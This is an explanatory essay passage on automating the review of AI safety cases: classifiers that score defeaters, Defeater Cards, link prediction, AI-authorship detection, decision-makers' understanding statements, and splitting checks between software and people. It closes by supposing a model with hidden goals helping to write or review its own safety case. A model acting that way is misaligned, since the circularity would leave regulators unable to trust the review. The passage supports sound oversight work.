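Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. They did not measure how many faults the models missed compared with human reviewers, and the models they used are now several generations old. Nobody appears to have published the same test with current models, which may well make fewer of these mistakes.

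### Can software judge the doubts that models raise?

A language model can write defeaters much faster than people can read them, so some researchers have tried to automate the sorting. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used 171 AI-written defeaters for two industrial cases, covering a car's cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it explained what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered.

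The experts often disagreed. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, compares how often two people agree (*p*ₒ) with how often they would agree by chance (*p*ₑ):

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts agreed 56% of the time on why the cruise control defeaters mattered, but chance alone would have produced 57%, so kappa was slightly below zero. The highest of the six kappa scores was 0.442, for agreement on where the flaws were in the cruise control case.

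Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier only on defeaters that the experts had scored the same way. It agreed with each expert more than the experts agreed with each other. This doesn't show that its scores were accurate, and the defeaters it learned from were probably the easier ones. Several of its measures also depend on how similar a defeater's wording is to the text of the case. A doubt about something the developer never mentioned could therefore score badly on those measures, although such doubts may be the most valuable.

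Recording doubts in a form that software can track may be more useful. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard card for each doubt, or defeater. The card states the affected claim, the reason for the doubt, the people or automated tools that raised it, the conditions that trigger it, the response and any remaining risk. It also has a version number and a status, such as open or mitigated. In the cyberattack case, one card could record the doubt that the released model behaves differently from the 14 March model. If the card listed further training as a trigger, a program could reopen it after every update.

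One of the sample cards, for a drone's system for avoiding other aircraft, shows why the links need checking. Gohar and colleagues label the affected claim G1.2 in their text but C3.2 on the card, where the wording is also slightly different. A program could report that the identifiers do not match, but a person would have to decide whether saying the system "identifies" hazards makes the same claim as saying it "identifies and classifies" them.

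The cards have appeared only in case studies, which did not test them on users. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. A program that counted closed cards would give such a developer a good score.

### Predicting links and detecting AI authorship

In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained software to predict which elements of a case should connect. Their data included 46 human-written cases and 217 written by GPT-4o. They scored the software by how often it ranked a real link above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best system trained and tested on human-written cases scored 0.855, but 0.677 when it used only the text of the elements and not their connections. A system trained only on GPT-4o's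 cases scored 0.667 on the human-written ones.

A regulator could use such software to suggest dependencies that an author may have left out. But the software learns which links are typical, and a new kind of AI system may have unusual ones. The regulator can't tell whether a link is justified just from how typical it is.

The same study found that software could usually tell human-written cases from GPT-4o's. The best systems were right about 97% of the time, or for roughly 70 of the 72 test cases, but labelling every case AI-written would have been right for 61. The software may have learned to recognise the format rather than the author, because 39 of the 46 human-written cases used a tree layout that none of the AI-written ones did. The researchers had also used GPT-4o to add the links to the AI-written cases in a separate step. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a case's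 argument was sound. A regulator would do better to require developers to disclose their use of AI, as ONR does, than to rely on a detector.

Its more useful finding is that GPT-4o's cases included most of the elements in the human-written ones but often connected them differently. If that is also true of newer models, an AI-written case could contain all the expected claims and evidence and still misstate how they depend on each other. Checking only that each item is present would not reveal the error.

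### Cases that nobody understands

In the past, a safety case showed that at least the people who wrote it understood the system. A language model can now produce a fluent case that no one at the company could have written. Bloomfield, one of the creators of Assurance 2.0, warns in *Understanding* (2026) that automation can make safety documents faster to produce and more consistent while fewer people understand the assumptions and risks.

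Bloomfield borrows the term *epistemic debt* from research on AI-assisted programming, where a program can gain features faster than its programmers learn to correct and maintain it. Readers may not notice how little they know because of the *illusion of explanatory depth*, which is people's tendency to believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A reviewer who finds a case easy to read could make the same mistake. Bloomfield acknowledges that the evidence on epistemic debt comes from programming, so its extent in safety work is unknown.

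*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes two additional documents. One of them, the *Understanding Basis*, builds on the safety case and explains why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It covers whether the argument is consistent, how the evidence supports it, whether any simplifications are accurate enough for the purpose, and how the case compares with other sources.

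In the *Personal Understanding Statement*, the decision-maker justifies their own understanding of the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making. They should be able to do five things for each of these. An official deciding on the cyberattack case might face questions like these about the argument.

| Ability | Question for the official |
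|---|---|
| Reason | Why do the forty tasks support the claim that the model lacks the skill? |
| Explain | Can you describe the argument in your own words to someone who has not read it? |
| Predict | What happens to the two legs if later training changed the model? |
| Challenge | How could the forty tasks give a misleading result? |
| Revise | What would have to change in the case if anyone could download the model? |

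Nobody can master every part of a large case, so in the statement the official separates what they understand directly from what they take on trust, and gives a reason for that trust. They also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. They may not need to know how the test software stores its results, but if they cannot explain why later training would leave the results unchanged, both legs of the argument are in doubt. They would then have to learn more, rely on someone else for a stated reason, or refuse to decide.

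A language model could write this statement too, so Barrett and colleagues suggest tests that would be harder to delegate to a model. Officials could defend the case without automated help, look for the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument, or work through the case with a fixed set of prompt words, as engineers do when they search for hazards.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two examples. One was a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products, with a safety argument that drew on DeepMind's case. The other was the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The exercise led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument, so the method can at least help people think. But they did not try the tests of understanding they devised, even on themselves. Nobody yet knows whether real decision-makers would pass, how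 long the tests would take, or whether people who pass make better decisions. An official could understand a case and still believe a false assumption in it.

### Dividing the work

A regulator could automate the exact checks now and run them as soon as a case arrives. If the file has broken links or tests run on the wrong model, the regulator can return it with a list of faults before any specialist reads it. Software can also list the claims to reopen after each update. These checks are reliable only for what the developer has recorded, so inspectors should still check a sample of the underlying documents for missing dependencies.

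Language models are better suited to suggesting questions. Each suggestion should cite the claim or evidence it concerns, so a person can quickly confirm or dismiss it. If a model finds no problems, the regulator should not count that as evidence that the case is sound. People still have to judge whether the warrants hold, whether the tests measure the right thing, which risks the case leaves out, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

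The division is harder to maintain when the developer and the reviewer use the same language model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model misses 20% of serious faults when it drafts a case, and a second model misses 20% when it reviews the case. If their mistakes were independent, only 4% of faults would get past both. If the same model did both jobs and missed the same faults each time, the review would catch none of the faults missed in drafting, and 20% would still get through.

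A second model may miss the same faults as the first. The four models that Yu and colleagues tested came from three companies, but all missed some unsupported claims and duplicate labels. The regulator can measure the overlap between two models by planting faults in copies of old cases and comparing which ones each model misses. If it planted 20 faults and each model missed four, it should expect about one fault to be missed by both if their mistakes were independent. If both missed the same four, the regulator should not count their checks as two separate reviews.

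Before relying on an AI review, a regulator should ask:

- Which models, and which versions, drafted the case, selected or summarised its evidence, and reviewed it?
- Did the reviewing model see the original test records or only the developer's summary of them?
- How many planted faults did it find, and which ones did the drafting model also miss?
- Who checked its findings, and can that person defend the case without it?
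- Is any of these models the one that the case is about?

Whether a model helped to write or review its own safety case matters most when the case claims that the model has no hidden goals. The model's work can be trusted only if that claim is true, so using the work to support the claim is circular. The safety case file would not show this circularity unless the developer had recorded the model's involvement as a dependency.
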